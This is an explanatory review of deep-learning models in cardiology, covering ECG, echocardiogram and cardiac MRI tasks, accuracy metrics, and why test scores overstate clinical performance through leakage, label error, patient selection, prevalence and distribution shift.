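# The Limits of Deep Learning in Clinical Cardiology: Reliability, Interpretability and Deployment

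## What do deep-learning models do in cardiology, and how is their accuracy scored?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic learns a skill from examples rather than from rules that a person wrote. Computers have used hand-written rules to read heart tracings for decades. Those older programs measured the heights and spacing of the waves and rarely came near a cardiologist's accuracy (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*). The breakthroughs came after 2015, when deep-learning networks began to extract their own features from the raw signal. Researchers now train these networks on three main kinds of heart recording, and many match specialists on stored test data, but whether they help patients is a separate question and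 harder to answer.

### The three recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Before each beat, an impulse spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract, and electrodes on the limbs and chest pick up the resulting voltages at the skin. The standard recording lasts 10 seconds and has 12 traces, called leads, which each show the impulse from a different angle. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of ECGs sampled 500 times a second, so a computer reads each one as a grid of 12 by 5,000 numbers.

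An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the heart. A sonographer presses a probe against the chest to send in pulses of sound, and the machine builds the video from the echoes. Different probe positions give different views; the apical four-chamber view, taken from the tip of the heart, shows all four chambers. The sonographer then measures dozens of quantities by hand, and a cardiologist interprets the video and measurements. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) calls this process a major bottleneck and reports that two experts often get different measurements.

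Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging (CMR) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to image a stack of parallel slices through the heart at many moments of the heartbeat, so a reader can measure a whole chamber without assuming its shape. With an injected contrast agent, CMR also shows scarring. It is slower and more expensive than ultrasound, and doctors mostly reserve it for cases that need precise volumes or a closer look at the tissue, according to *Exploration of the Pathogenesis and Treatment of Heart Failure*.

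### Ejection fraction

Much of the research aims at one number. The left ventricle is the chamber that pumps blood to the body, and its ejection fraction (LVEF) is the percentage of its blood that it pushes out with each beat:

LVEF = (volume when fullest − volume when emptiest) ÷ volume when fullest × 100

A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 48 ml after contracting has an LVEF of 60%. The American Heart Association's *Ejection Fraction Heart Failure Measurement* puts the normal range at 55% to 70%. It also notes that a person can have a normal LVEF and still have heart failure. A stiff ventricle that fills poorly may eject a normal percentage of its blood but still pump too little.

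LVEF guides treatment largely because trials selected patients by it. According to *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction in Heart Failure*, the SOLVD trial of 1992 was the first to do so and all major trials followed, though their cut-offs varied widely. *Heart Failure Syndromes* traces the 40% cut-off to studies of patients after a heart attack, and the 35% cut-off to trials of devices and drugs in heart failure of any cause. Doctors still offer an implantable defibrillator, which ends dangerous heart rhythms with an electrical pulse, to certain heart-failure patients whose LVEF stays at 35% or less despite medication (European Society of Cardiology, 2026).

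The cutoffs also change. Until August 2026, European doctors classified heart failure with an LVEF of 41% to 49% as a separate category. The European Society of Cardiology's new guidelines remove that category and count everything below 50% as reduced. A model trained to flag an LVEF of 40% or less therefore now misses some patients who have heart failure with reduced ejection fraction under the European definition.

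### Three typical tasks

The first task is classification, in which a model takes an ECG and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a list. A cardiologist could read some of these diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers), from the same tracing, but human readers see others poorly or not at all. In one contest that Lin and colleagues tabulate, attending physicians recognised an average of 23.5% of cases of high blood potassium from the ECG, while a network recognised 67.5% with about the same rate of false alarms. The organisers had raised the proportion of cases in the test set, so neither figure carries over to a normal clinic. The name AI-ECG usually refers to models of this kind, which look for disease that a human reader may not see in the ECG.

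A model that estimates LVEF from an echocardiogram takes a video and returns a percentage rather than a category.

On CMR, deep-learning models are usually used for segmentation, or outlining the heart's structures. The model assigns every pixel to the left ventricle's cavity, its muscle, the right ventricle's cavity or the background. To calculate a volume, software multiplies the outlined area in each slice by the distance between slices and adds the results. For example, ten slices 1 cm apart with an average area of 12 cm² give 120 ml. The LVEF is calculated from the left ventricle's volumes when it is fullest and when it is emptiest.

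### How a network turns a recording into an answer

A convolutional network applies filters to its input. A filter is a short row of weights, or a small square of them for an image. The program slides the filter along the input, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them at each position and adds the products. The sum is high wherever the signal resembles the filter's pattern, such as a steep upstroke. The program sets negative sums to zero, keeps only the largest in each neighbourhood and passes the shortened result to the next layer, whose filters combine small patterns into bigger ones. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer of a typical example, the Mayo Clinic's network for low LVEF. The program cuts the ECG into two-second pieces that overlap by one second.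 Six convolutional layers process the leads separately, one more layer combines them, and a few ordinary layers reduce the result to a number between 0 and 1. Filters for video also extend through time. In networks used for outlining, the last layers restore the image to full size and give each pixel a class.

A transformer first cuts the input into patches, such as fractions of a second of ECG or small squares of an image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Each layer then rewrites every list as a weighted average of information from all the patches, a step called attention. To find the weights, the program computes a "query" and a "key" from each patch, multiplies one patch's query by every patch's key, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Attention can thus relate two heartbeats eight seconds apart in a single layer, while a convolutional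 network needs several. A final calculation turns the lists into a probability, a percentage or an outline. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECG transformer that its developers first trained on 800,035 unlabelled ECGs. This makes it a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

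Either kind of network starts with random weights, and its answers are useless until it is trained on labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as an ECG with the LVEF that an echocardiogram measured in the same patient. The program computes the network's output, scores the error, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. This procedure is usually called gradient descent with backpropagation (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026, *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*). For yes-or-no questions, a common error score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If a patient has a low LVEF, an output of 0.2 gives an error score of 1.61, and an output of 0.8 gives 0.22. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts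 the label, even one unrelated to the heart, and the network learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. Developers therefore hold back some patients from training and test the finished network on them.

### How researchers score the answers

A model might screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a low LVEF. It gives each patient a probability of having a low LVEF and flags those above a cut-off. If it flags 85 of the 100 patients with a low LVEF, its sensitivity is 85%. If it leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so these two figures describe the model at only one cut-off.

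The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient with the disease scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would not change it. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease.

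The usual measure of accuracy for quantities is the mean absolute error. If the true LVEFs are 60%, 45% and 30% and the model returns 56%, 47% and 36%, the errors are 4, 2 and 6 points, with a mean of 4. Current models are about this accurate. Heo and colleagues report that a 2025 model, trained on 1.2 million echocardiogram videos, had a mean error of 4.2 points on patients from its home health system and 4.5 on outside patients. An error of 4 points hardly matters at an LVEF of 60%, but at 37% it can put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for a defibrillator.

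The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap. It is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the expert's outline covers 100 pixels, the model's covers 120 and they share 99, the score is 198/220, or 0.90. *From Automated ECG Interpretation to Multimodal Cardiovascular Intelligence* (Rech, 2026) gives a score of about 0.92 for models that outline the left ventricle on echocardiograms. The same error lowers the score more when the structure is small. A model that draws a square one pixel too small on every side scores 0.95 if the true square is 40 pixels wide, but 0.78 if it is 10 pixels wide.

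### The public datasets

Most published comparisons use a few free ECG datasets. PTB-XL comes from Germany's national metrology institute. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) released it in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* with 21,837 ten-second ECGs, recorded on one manufacturer's devices between 1989 and 1996. It now has 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, according to *ECG-image-database*. Its labels draw on 71 standard statements about rhythm, waveform and diagnosis. Cardiologists wrote about two thirds of the initial reports behind those labels, and the ECG machine generated most of the rest. MIMIC-IV-ECG is far larger and links its ECGs to hospital records. It has some 800,000 ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients seen at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Newer datasets are larger still. Carvalho, Schön and colleagues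 (2025) assembled CODE-II from 2.7 million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth network, though only a subset is publicly available.

The standard dataset for echocardiography is EchoNet-Dynamic, which has 10,030 four-chamber videos, each from a different patient at Stanford. According to Stanford AIMI's *EchoNet-Dynamic Cardiac Ultrasound*, each video comes with the LVEF, the two volumes used to calculate it, and a sonographer's tracing of the left ventricle. CAMUS, from the university hospital of Saint-Étienne in France, covers 500 patients in two views, with outlines of the left ventricle, its muscle and the left atrium, according to *Echo-ODE*. For CMR, researchers mostly use ACDC, the dataset from the 2017 Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge. It covers 150 patients from the university hospital of Dijon in five equal groups, one with healthy hearts and four with different kinds of heart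 disease.

Four of these datasets (MIMIC-IV-ECG and the three imaging collections) each come from a single hospital or medical centre. A model trained on one part of such a dataset and tested on another has been exposed only to data from that centre's machines, staff and patients.

### From a test score to a benefit

A 2019 result from the Mayo Clinic drew many researchers to the field. A team trained a convolutional network on paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients to detect an LVEF of 35% or less from the ECG alone, which no cardiologist can do reliably. On 52,870 other Mayo patients, the network reached an AUROC of 0.93, with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Gerlt and colleagues add that patients whom the network flagged although their LVEF was not low later developed a low LVEF at about four times the rate of those it had not flagged.

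The results above come from an internal test, which used patients from the institution that supplied the training data. External validation uses patients from elsewhere, and the results can differ a lot. Attia and colleagues ran the same network, unchanged, on 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities. The AUROC was 0.82. At the original cut-off of 0.256, the network flagged only 7 of the 26 people with a low LVEF. A cut-off of 0.0163 would have caught 22 of them, but it would also have flagged 36% of everyone tested. With only 26 cases the estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.75 to 0.90), but the loss of sensitivity at the original cut-off is too large to be explained by chance. Independent researchers often cannot run such a check because the model is unavailable. Bollmann and colleagues cite an audit that found only 4 of 51 published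 models for low LVEF available for independent testing.

Validation on stored recordings still leaves out the practical problems of a working clinic, so prospective studies apply the model to patients as they arrive. One external validation at four American health systems gives an idea of how much such problems can affect accuracy. Of 16,000 stored ECGs, 2,040 did not meet the software's input requirements. Sensitivity for an LVEF of 40% or less was 84.5% on the usable recordings, but 76.5% when the researchers included patients whose recordings the software could not process.

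Authorisation is a regulator's legal decision to let a company sell one fixed version of a product for one stated purpose. A good study of a research model does not produce that product or the paperwork behind it. Even after authorisation, a hospital has to buy the software and connect it to its ECG machines, and doctors have to act on the output. In two randomised trials that Bollmann and colleagues review, about half of the flagged patients had no further work-up.

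A correct flag can improve a patient's outcome only if someone orders an echocardiogram, the scan confirms the low LVEF, and the patient starts treatment sooner than they otherwise would have and stays on it. The US Food and Drug Administration has already cleared software that flags an LVEF of 40% or less from a 12-lead ECG. But Bollmann and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2026 and found no trial evidence yet that such screening keeps patients out of hospital or prolongs their lives.

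## Why can a high test score overstate accuracy in the clinic?

A test score can be misleading even when the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients. The same person may appear in both the training and test sets, or the labels may be wrong. The test may leave out patients who are hard to judge, and the disease may be more common in the test set than in the clinic. All of these problems have known remedies, though some take far more work than others.

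### The same patient in training and test data

If developers split their data by recording or by heartbeat rather than by patient, one person's data can end up in both the training and test sets, a problem called data leakage. The shape of a heartbeat on the ECG varies from person to person but stays much the same from beat to beat in one person. Suppose a network trains on 80 beats from one patient, all labeled "inferior infarction" (a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart), and is tested on the patient's other 20. It can label those 20 correctly because they look like the first 80, even if it has learned nothing about infarctions in general. It can't rely on that resemblance with a new patient, because it hasn't trained on any of that patient's beats.

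Fu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Network with Attention Mechanism for Detection and Location of Myocardial Infarction*, measured the effect on PTB, an older dataset from the German institute that released PTB-XL. They trained and tested the same network design under both kinds of split. The network sorted beats into six classes, one for healthy volunteers and five for different infarct locations. Accuracy fell from 99.11% with beats split at random to 62.94% with patients kept apart, where it ranged from 46% to 75% across the five rounds of testing. On the easier task of detecting any infarction, accuracy fell only from 99.93% to 96.50%. Leakage may not explain the whole 36-point drop, since keeping patients apart also left the infarct types unevenly spread between training and test sets. Later work has narrowed the gap. *A Multi-Domain Feature Fusion CNN for Myocardial Infarction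 Detection and Localization* (2025) reports 84.86% accuracy on PTB with patients kept apart, but the model's average sensitivity across 12 classes was only 62.96%, and it detected none of the posterior infarctions.

The inflation can be even larger for rare kinds of heartbeat. The usual benchmark, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, has about 110,000 beats but only 47 patients. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares the two splits for an earlier convolutional network. When no patient was in both the training and test sets, the network found 9.7% of supraventricular ectopic beats, which arise above the ventricles but outside the heart's normal pacemaker. When beats were split at random, it appeared to find 90.0%. For fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal impulse merge, the figure rose from 0.5% to 87.5%.

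Most studies of ECG arrhythmia classification use heartbeats from the same patients for training and testing, which can inflate the test score. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) checked 122 studies, most of them chosen for their high citation counts, and found that only 37 kept the patients in the two sets separate. Even the standard patient-level split of the MIT-BIH database has a small leak, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same person but one is in the training half and the other in the test half.

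Leakage has little effect on test scores when most patients contribute a single recording, as in PTB-XL. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020) reports that a group of networks reached an AUROC of 0.937 on that dataset with a random split and 0.934 with a patient-level split. The paper cites this difference as evidence of leakage, but it is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.005 on each figure, and one of the individual networks scored slightly lower with the random split.

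The remedy is to assign patients, rather than recordings, to the training or test set. The Mayo network for low LVEF and several other major AI-ECG models were developed with data split this way, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026). Other papers in the review describe a split by date, by recording or simply by "dataset", which does not rule out the same patient appearing in both sets.

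Sometimes a patient-level split is not enough, because public archives can contain the same recording more than once. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (2026), several networks reached an implausible 100% accuracy until the researchers removed the duplicates. They found them by comparing the signals themselves, since copies can have different file names or be in different folders. Other archives do not identify patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) used one of these to train detectors for an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which leaves a distinctive slur at the start of each beat. The researchers treated every recording as a separate patient and then checked the positive cases for near-identical signals. That check rules out obvious copies, but it could miss two recordings of one patient made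 years apart.

### Labels that are partly wrong

A test score measures agreement with the labels. PTB-XL's labels come from readings of the ECGs themselves, and *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* points out that the dataset has no clinical ground truth, such as a scan that would confirm the diagnosis. A model with a perfect score on PTB-XL would agree with the readers every time, including when they were wrong.

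Cardiologists disagree about heart rhythms more than a single set of labels suggests. Gerlt and colleagues describe a test in which a committee of cardiologists agreed on the rhythm in each recording. Performance was measured by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Against the committee's labels, individual cardiologists had an average F1 of 0.780, and a network scored 0.837. If one of those cardiologists had labelled the test set alone, many of the labels would have been different, which would have changed the network's score.

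Some labels are also vague. One PTB-XL label, "non-specific intraventricular conduction disturbance", covers various delays in the spread of the impulse through the ventricles. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* reports an AUROC of 0.74 for this label. When the researchers divided the recordings into two clusters, the AUROC was 0.91 in one and 0.59 in the other, and most recordings in the second cluster also had the label "normal ECG". The model may be poor at those cases, or the cardiologists may have applied the label inconsistently, and the score is not enough to tell which.

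Random errors in test labels usually make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, but 10 of them are labeled healthy and 18 healthy patients are labeled as having the disease. A perfect model flags the 100 patients who have the disease. Only 90 of them are among the 108 patients labeled as having it, so the model's measured sensitivity is 90/108, or 83%.

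Systematic errors in the labels can raise a network's test score while making its diagnoses worse. If an ECG machine always mistakes a certain harmless pattern for an infarction, and its reports supply the labels for both training and testing, a network that copies the mistake scores higher than it would by classifying the pattern correctly.

LVEF labels also vary, although they look more objective because they are numbers. The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference between two measurements that measurement error alone is unlikely to produce. For an expert measuring LVEF on CMR, it is 8.7%, mostly because repeat measurements of the same patient differ. So if a patient's LVEF goes from 50% to 44% between two scans, the heart may not have changed.

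That figure also gives a rough idea of the error in a single label. The usual formula is

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the error in one measurement. The factor 1.96 covers 95% of a bell curve, and √2 is there because both measurements contain error. If the 8.7% means 8.7 points of LVEF, s is about 3.1 points. A patient whose true LVEF is 42% then has about a one-in-four chance of a measurement of 40% or less, and so of a "low ejection fraction" label in a study with that cut-off. And a model that returned the true LVEF every time would still have a mean absolute error of about 2.5 points against one expert's measurements. The echocardiogram model in the previous section had a mean error of 4.2 points. Its labels came from ultrasound, so the 2.5 does not carry over exactly, but some of the 4.2 points must be error in the labels.

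The remedy is to have several people read each case. Two cardiologists independently labelled every MIT-BIH recording, then resolved their differences, according to Silva and colleagues. For measurements, researchers can average the readings. Averaging three would reduce an error of 3.1 points to about 1.8, but only if the errors are independent. Three experts who outline the same blurred scan will share whatever error comes from the blur. When another test can settle the diagnosis, as a blood test can for high potassium, its result is a better label than any number of opinions about the ECG.

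### Patients whom a doctor had already selected

To train a model that detects a low LVEF from an ECG, developers need patients who have had both an ECG and an echocardiogram. Doctors order echocardiograms for reasons such as breathlessness, a murmur or known heart disease. Most people without such a reason have no LVEF on file, so they are missing from both the training and test sets. Even a high test score is therefore weak evidence of the model's accuracy for these people.

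In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,142 patients of this kind to detect an LVEF of 40% or less. They tested it on 4,092 patients from three other clinical sites, where it had a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%. The paper presents the model as a way to find a condition that often causes no symptoms, yet 1,473 of the test patients (36%) had a diagnosis of heart failure.

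The paper also reports sensitivity by accompanying disease, and it stayed between 79.6% and 85.9% in every group. Those groups do not include patients without a heart-failure diagnosis, the people screening is meant to find, but their results can be calculated by subtraction. In the whole test set, 357 patients had a low LVEF and the model flagged 290 of them. Among the patients with diagnosed heart failure, 325 had a low LVEF and the model flagged 278. That leaves 32 patients with a low LVEF and no diagnosis, of whom the model flagged 12, a sensitivity of 38%.

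With so few patients, the true figure could be between about 23% and 55%, but even 55% is far below 81%. The problem could be worse, because some of the heart-failure diagnoses may have followed from the same echocardiogram that supplied the label. The result also fits the Mayo network's low sensitivity in the general population of two Russian cities.

Specificity changes in the opposite direction to sensitivity. In Ozek and colleagues' test, it was 57.0% in patients with cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) and 89.3% in patients under 60. A model tested on referred patients may therefore raise fewer false alarms per person in a healthier population but miss a larger share of the people who have the disease.

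A test is also easier when the controls are clearly healthy. Fu and colleagues compared 148 patients who had had an infarction with 52 healthy volunteers, and left out the other 90 people in the dataset. Doctors in an emergency department rarely have to distinguish patients with an infarction from healthy people. The hard cases are people whose chest pain has another cause, or whose ECG was already abnormal for another reason. A test that excludes these people cannot measure how often the model confuses them with patients who have had an infarction.

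Testing only on clean recordings can also overstate accuracy. A technical expert who checked PTB-XL noted noise or drift in about 22% of its ECGs, and a study that dropped these recordings would probably be removing the harder ones. The industry standard for testing arrhythmia detectors recommends excluding stretches of ventricular flutter or fibrillation and patients with pacemakers, who account for 4 of the 48 recordings in MIT-BIH. These exclusions make studies comparable, but hospitals treat patients with pacemakers. They also treat patients whose recordings a model cannot process, and counting those patients lowered the sensitivity in the validation at four American health systems.

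Patients can also bias a study's results by choosing whether to complete follow-up. In the Apple Heart Study, which used a rule-based algorithm rather than deep learning, a smartwatch notified 2,161 people of an irregular pulse. The study reported a positive predictive value of 0.84 for atrial fibrillation, but Gerlt and colleagues note that only 450 of those people, about 21%, sent back an ECG patch that researchers could analyse. It is unknown whether the rest had the same rate of atrial fibrillation.

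The remedy is consecutive recruitment, in which researchers enrol every eligible person who arrives, give them all both tests regardless of what the doctor suspects, and count the unusable recordings. This is expensive when the disease is rare. The Russian study measured LVEF in more than 4,000 adults and still found too few cases for a precise estimate. Researchers can cut the cost by scanning everyone the model flags and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to represent the whole group.

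### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

A doctor looking at a flag needs to know the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). It follows by Bayes' rule from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence p, the share of everyone tested who has the disease. A fraction sensitivity × p of the people tested have the disease and get a flag. A fraction (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) do not have it and get a flag anyway. So

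PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table applies the Mayo network's sensitivity (86.3%) and specificity (85.7%) to 10,000 people at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence of low LVEF | People with low LVEF | Correctly flagged | People without it | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,315 | 5,000 | 715 | 86% |
| 8.7% | 870 | 751 | 9,130 | 1,306 | 37% |
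| 2% | 200 | 173 | 9,800 | 1,401 | 11% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. At 2% prevalence, most flags are wrong because there are 49 people without the disease for every person with it, and the model flags 14.3% of the people without it. The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common the disease is. The top row shows the PPV that researchers report when they build a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and treat the result as if it applied to a clinic.

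Ozek and colleagues' results agree with the formula. At a prevalence of 8.72%, their model had a PPV of 29.1%. They put the prevalence in the general population at 3% to 6%, which would lower the PPV. Among their patients without a heart-failure diagnosis, the prevalence was only 1.2%. The same subtraction as before gives about 330 flags in this group, of which 12 were correct, for a PPV of about 4%.

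A model with a low PPV can still be useful. At 2% prevalence, a hospital that scanned everyone would do 50 echocardiograms for each case it found. If it scanned only the people the Mayo network flagged, it would do about nine. An echocardiogram is safe, so a false alarm mainly means an extra scan, a wait and worry. But a hospital that plans for 200 scans because 200 people have the disease will have planned far too few if the network flags 1,574 patients.

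A higher cut-off can raise the PPV, but it misses more cases. Screening only people at higher risk can also raise it. Suppose a programme uses health records to select 2,500 of the 10,000 people in the bottom row, and this group contains 120 of the 200 cases, a prevalence of 4.8%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the network would correctly flag 104 people and wrongly flag 340, for a PPV of 23%. False alarms would fall by three quarters, but the programme would find 104 cases instead of 173.

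*An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Cheng, 2026) describes a model that combined electronic health records with ECGs to select suitable patients and screen them for structural heart disease (faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers).

In Ozek and colleagues' test, screening only the patients with a heart-failure diagnosis would have raised the PPV from 29% to 42%, but their doctors already knew they had heart problems. A useful selection rule has to find people at high risk who have no diagnosis yet, and their records may contain little information because they seldom see a doctor. Selecting patients also changes the mix being tested, so the sensitivity and specificity from an earlier test may no longer hold. Researchers would have to scan some of the people a rule leaves out to find out how many cases it misses.

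## Why do models lose accuracy in another hospital, on another machine or in another patient group?

A model can do well in a fair test at one hospital and still lose accuracy at the next, because the new patients and machines differ from those in its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. The loss can be almost nothing, or large enough to make the model much less useful. Both the size of the loss and the remedy depend on what has changed.

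### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model can lose accuracy when its input recordings change, even if the disease is the same. ECG machines use a low-pass filter to remove rapid fluctuations such as muscle noise, but the filter also blunts the sharp peak of each heartbeat. Two hospitals with different filter settings would get different recordings from the same heart, and a network trained on sharp peaks may respond weakly to blunt ones.

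A model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, falls when the disease is rarer. One recent model uses eight seconds of heart sounds and a single ECG lead to detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In its validation study, 37.8% of the flagged patients had moderate or severe stenosis. Kothamasu, Sultana and Turaka (2026) point out in a letter about that study, *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Using Phonocardiogram and Single‐Lead ECG*, that all 951 patients already had an echocardiogram booked. Doctors would use the model earlier, to decide who needs the scan, when the disease is rarer. If the odds of disease were a quarter as high before referral, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall to about 13%.

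Finally, the correct answer for the same input can differ. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied deaths within 30 days of aortic valve replacement through a catheter. At one of five Dutch hospitals, 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four. When the researchers weighted that hospital's patients to resemble the others in age, heart function and other recorded details, the figure rose only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records may therefore have had a lower risk there, though with only about 45 deaths at that hospital, the difference could be due to chance. A new definition of a disease, such as the 2026 European change to the LVEF threshold, can also change the correct label for the same ECG.

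A hospital can often correct for changed inputs by converting its recordings, and it can move the model's cut-off if the disease is rarer. A changed relation between input and label is harder to notice because the inputs may look normal. The hospital has to compare the model's answers with new labels of its own to find it.

### Shortcuts

A model is especially likely to lose accuracy in a new setting if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists the usual sources: scanner artefacts, scanning protocols, an unbalanced mix of patients, and hospital routines. A network will learn such a feature if it is easier to detect than the disease.

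*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear opportunity for a shortcut in PTB-XL. At one of the dataset's sites, 82% of the ECGs from one device were normal, compared with 29% of those from another. A rule that called every ECG from the first device normal and every ECG from the second abnormal would use no information about the heart. If each device had recorded the same number of ECGs, the rule would still be right 76% of the time. At a hospital that assigned patients to the two devices at random, it would do no better than chance.

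A device can leave a trace in the signal without the model relying on it, so the researchers tested for reliance directly. They froze the weights of an existing ECG network and trained two separate final layers on its output. The first layer learned from the original data, and the second from examples weighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. The researchers then reweighted the test ECGs, first to preserve the link between device and diagnosis and then to reverse it. If the reversal reduced the first layer's AUROC more than the second's, the extra loss had to come from the first layer's reliance on the device or on something that went with it.

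The extra loss was 0.023 for ECGFounder, a foundation model, and 0.060 for CLEF-Small, a single-lead network, even though the device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's output. The researchers found no reliance on the device when they tested a different pair of devices that had almost no link to the diagnosis.

They also deleted the part of each network's output that best separated the two devices. For ECGFounder, this removed 91% of the extra loss and lowered AUROC on ordinary test data by only 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it removed 63% and lowered AUROC by 0.039. The devices had recorded different patients in different years, and a predictor that used only age, sex and recording year had an extra loss of 0.061. A trace of the device can therefore contain information about the patients, and deleting it can make a model worse.

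### ECG models at new hospitals

A network receives an ECG as a list of numbers, and the sampling rate determines the time between them. The main spike of a normal heartbeat lasts about 90 milliseconds, which is 45 samples at 500 per second but about 22 at 250. A network trained at the higher rate could therefore classify an abnormally wide spike recorded at the lower rate as normal. Software can convert one rate to the other, but it cannot restore detail that the slower recording missed.

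Electrode placement changes the signal in ways that software cannot easily undo. Placing a chest electrode one rib space too high alters the shape of the spike and can make the recording look like that of an old infarction. Swapping the two arm electrodes inverts the signal in one of the leads.

Noise is another difference, but its effect is hard to judge from existing tests. *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a small heartbeat classifier that was 98.97% accurate on clean signals and 98.36% accurate on a mix that included noisy ones. Its developers split the data by heartbeat rather than by patient, so the test shows little about how accurate the model would be on noisy signals from new patients.

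An ECG machine's filter setting can stop a model from working altogether. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial version of the Mayo network at four American health systems. The software rejected 2,040 ECGs, 1,719 of them because of the machine's low-pass filter setting. It performed well on the ECGs it accepted, with an AUROC of 0.92 and no significant difference between sites or between the two makes of ECG machine. Anumana, the company behind the software, paid for the study, but only the Mayo Clinic had access to the data.

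The table lists that result with others. Ozek and colleagues' 2026 vision transformer and a network described in *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* also kept their accuracy. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reports a much larger loss of accuracy for a model that looks for a tear in the wall of the aorta.

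| Model | Target | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | External patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo network | LVEF of 35% or less | 0.93 | 0.82 | General population of two Russian cities |
| Commercial version of the Mayo network | LVEF of 40% or less | 0.93 (original network, 35% cut-off) | 0.92 | Four US health systems |
| Vision transformer | LVEF of 40% or less | 0.880 | 0.878 | 4,092 patients at three US sites |
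| Transfer-learning network | Weak left ventricle | 0.953 | 0.947 | A second hospital |
| Aortic dissection model | Torn aorta | 0.86 | 0.67 | An outside hospital |

The three models that stayed accurate were all tested on people who had an echocardiogram in ordinary care, like the patients in their training data. The Mayo network did far worse in the general population. A change in the type of patient may therefore reduce accuracy more than a change of hospital.

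The vision transformer's external test was also limited to health systems that had supplied training data. The three test sites had supplied none themselves, but sites in one system may share equipment and procedures, which would make the test easier. Even so, the AUROC was 0.917 at one site, 0.873 at another and 0.836 at the third. This spread of 0.081 is far larger than the 0.002 difference between the internal and external averages. A convolutional network trained on the same patients was just as stable on average, at 0.854 internally and 0.853 externally, so the transformer design does not explain the stability.

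Other external tests of models for low LVEF gave broadly similar results. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* combined five of these tests, which included 101,875 patients and defined low LVEF using cut-offs of 40% or 50%. The pooled sensitivity was 86% and the pooled specificity was 79%.

Models that predict future events do worse in external tests than models that assess the heart's current state. According to Lin and colleagues, ECG models that predict death or future atrial fibrillation lost 5% to 20% of their AUROC in external tests. One model's specificity fell from 75.8% at the academic centre that developed it to 32.8% in the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. A patient's chance of dying within a few years depends on treatment, income and other illnesses as well as on the heart,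 so an ECG's link to the outcome is likely to vary more between places than its link to current LVEF.

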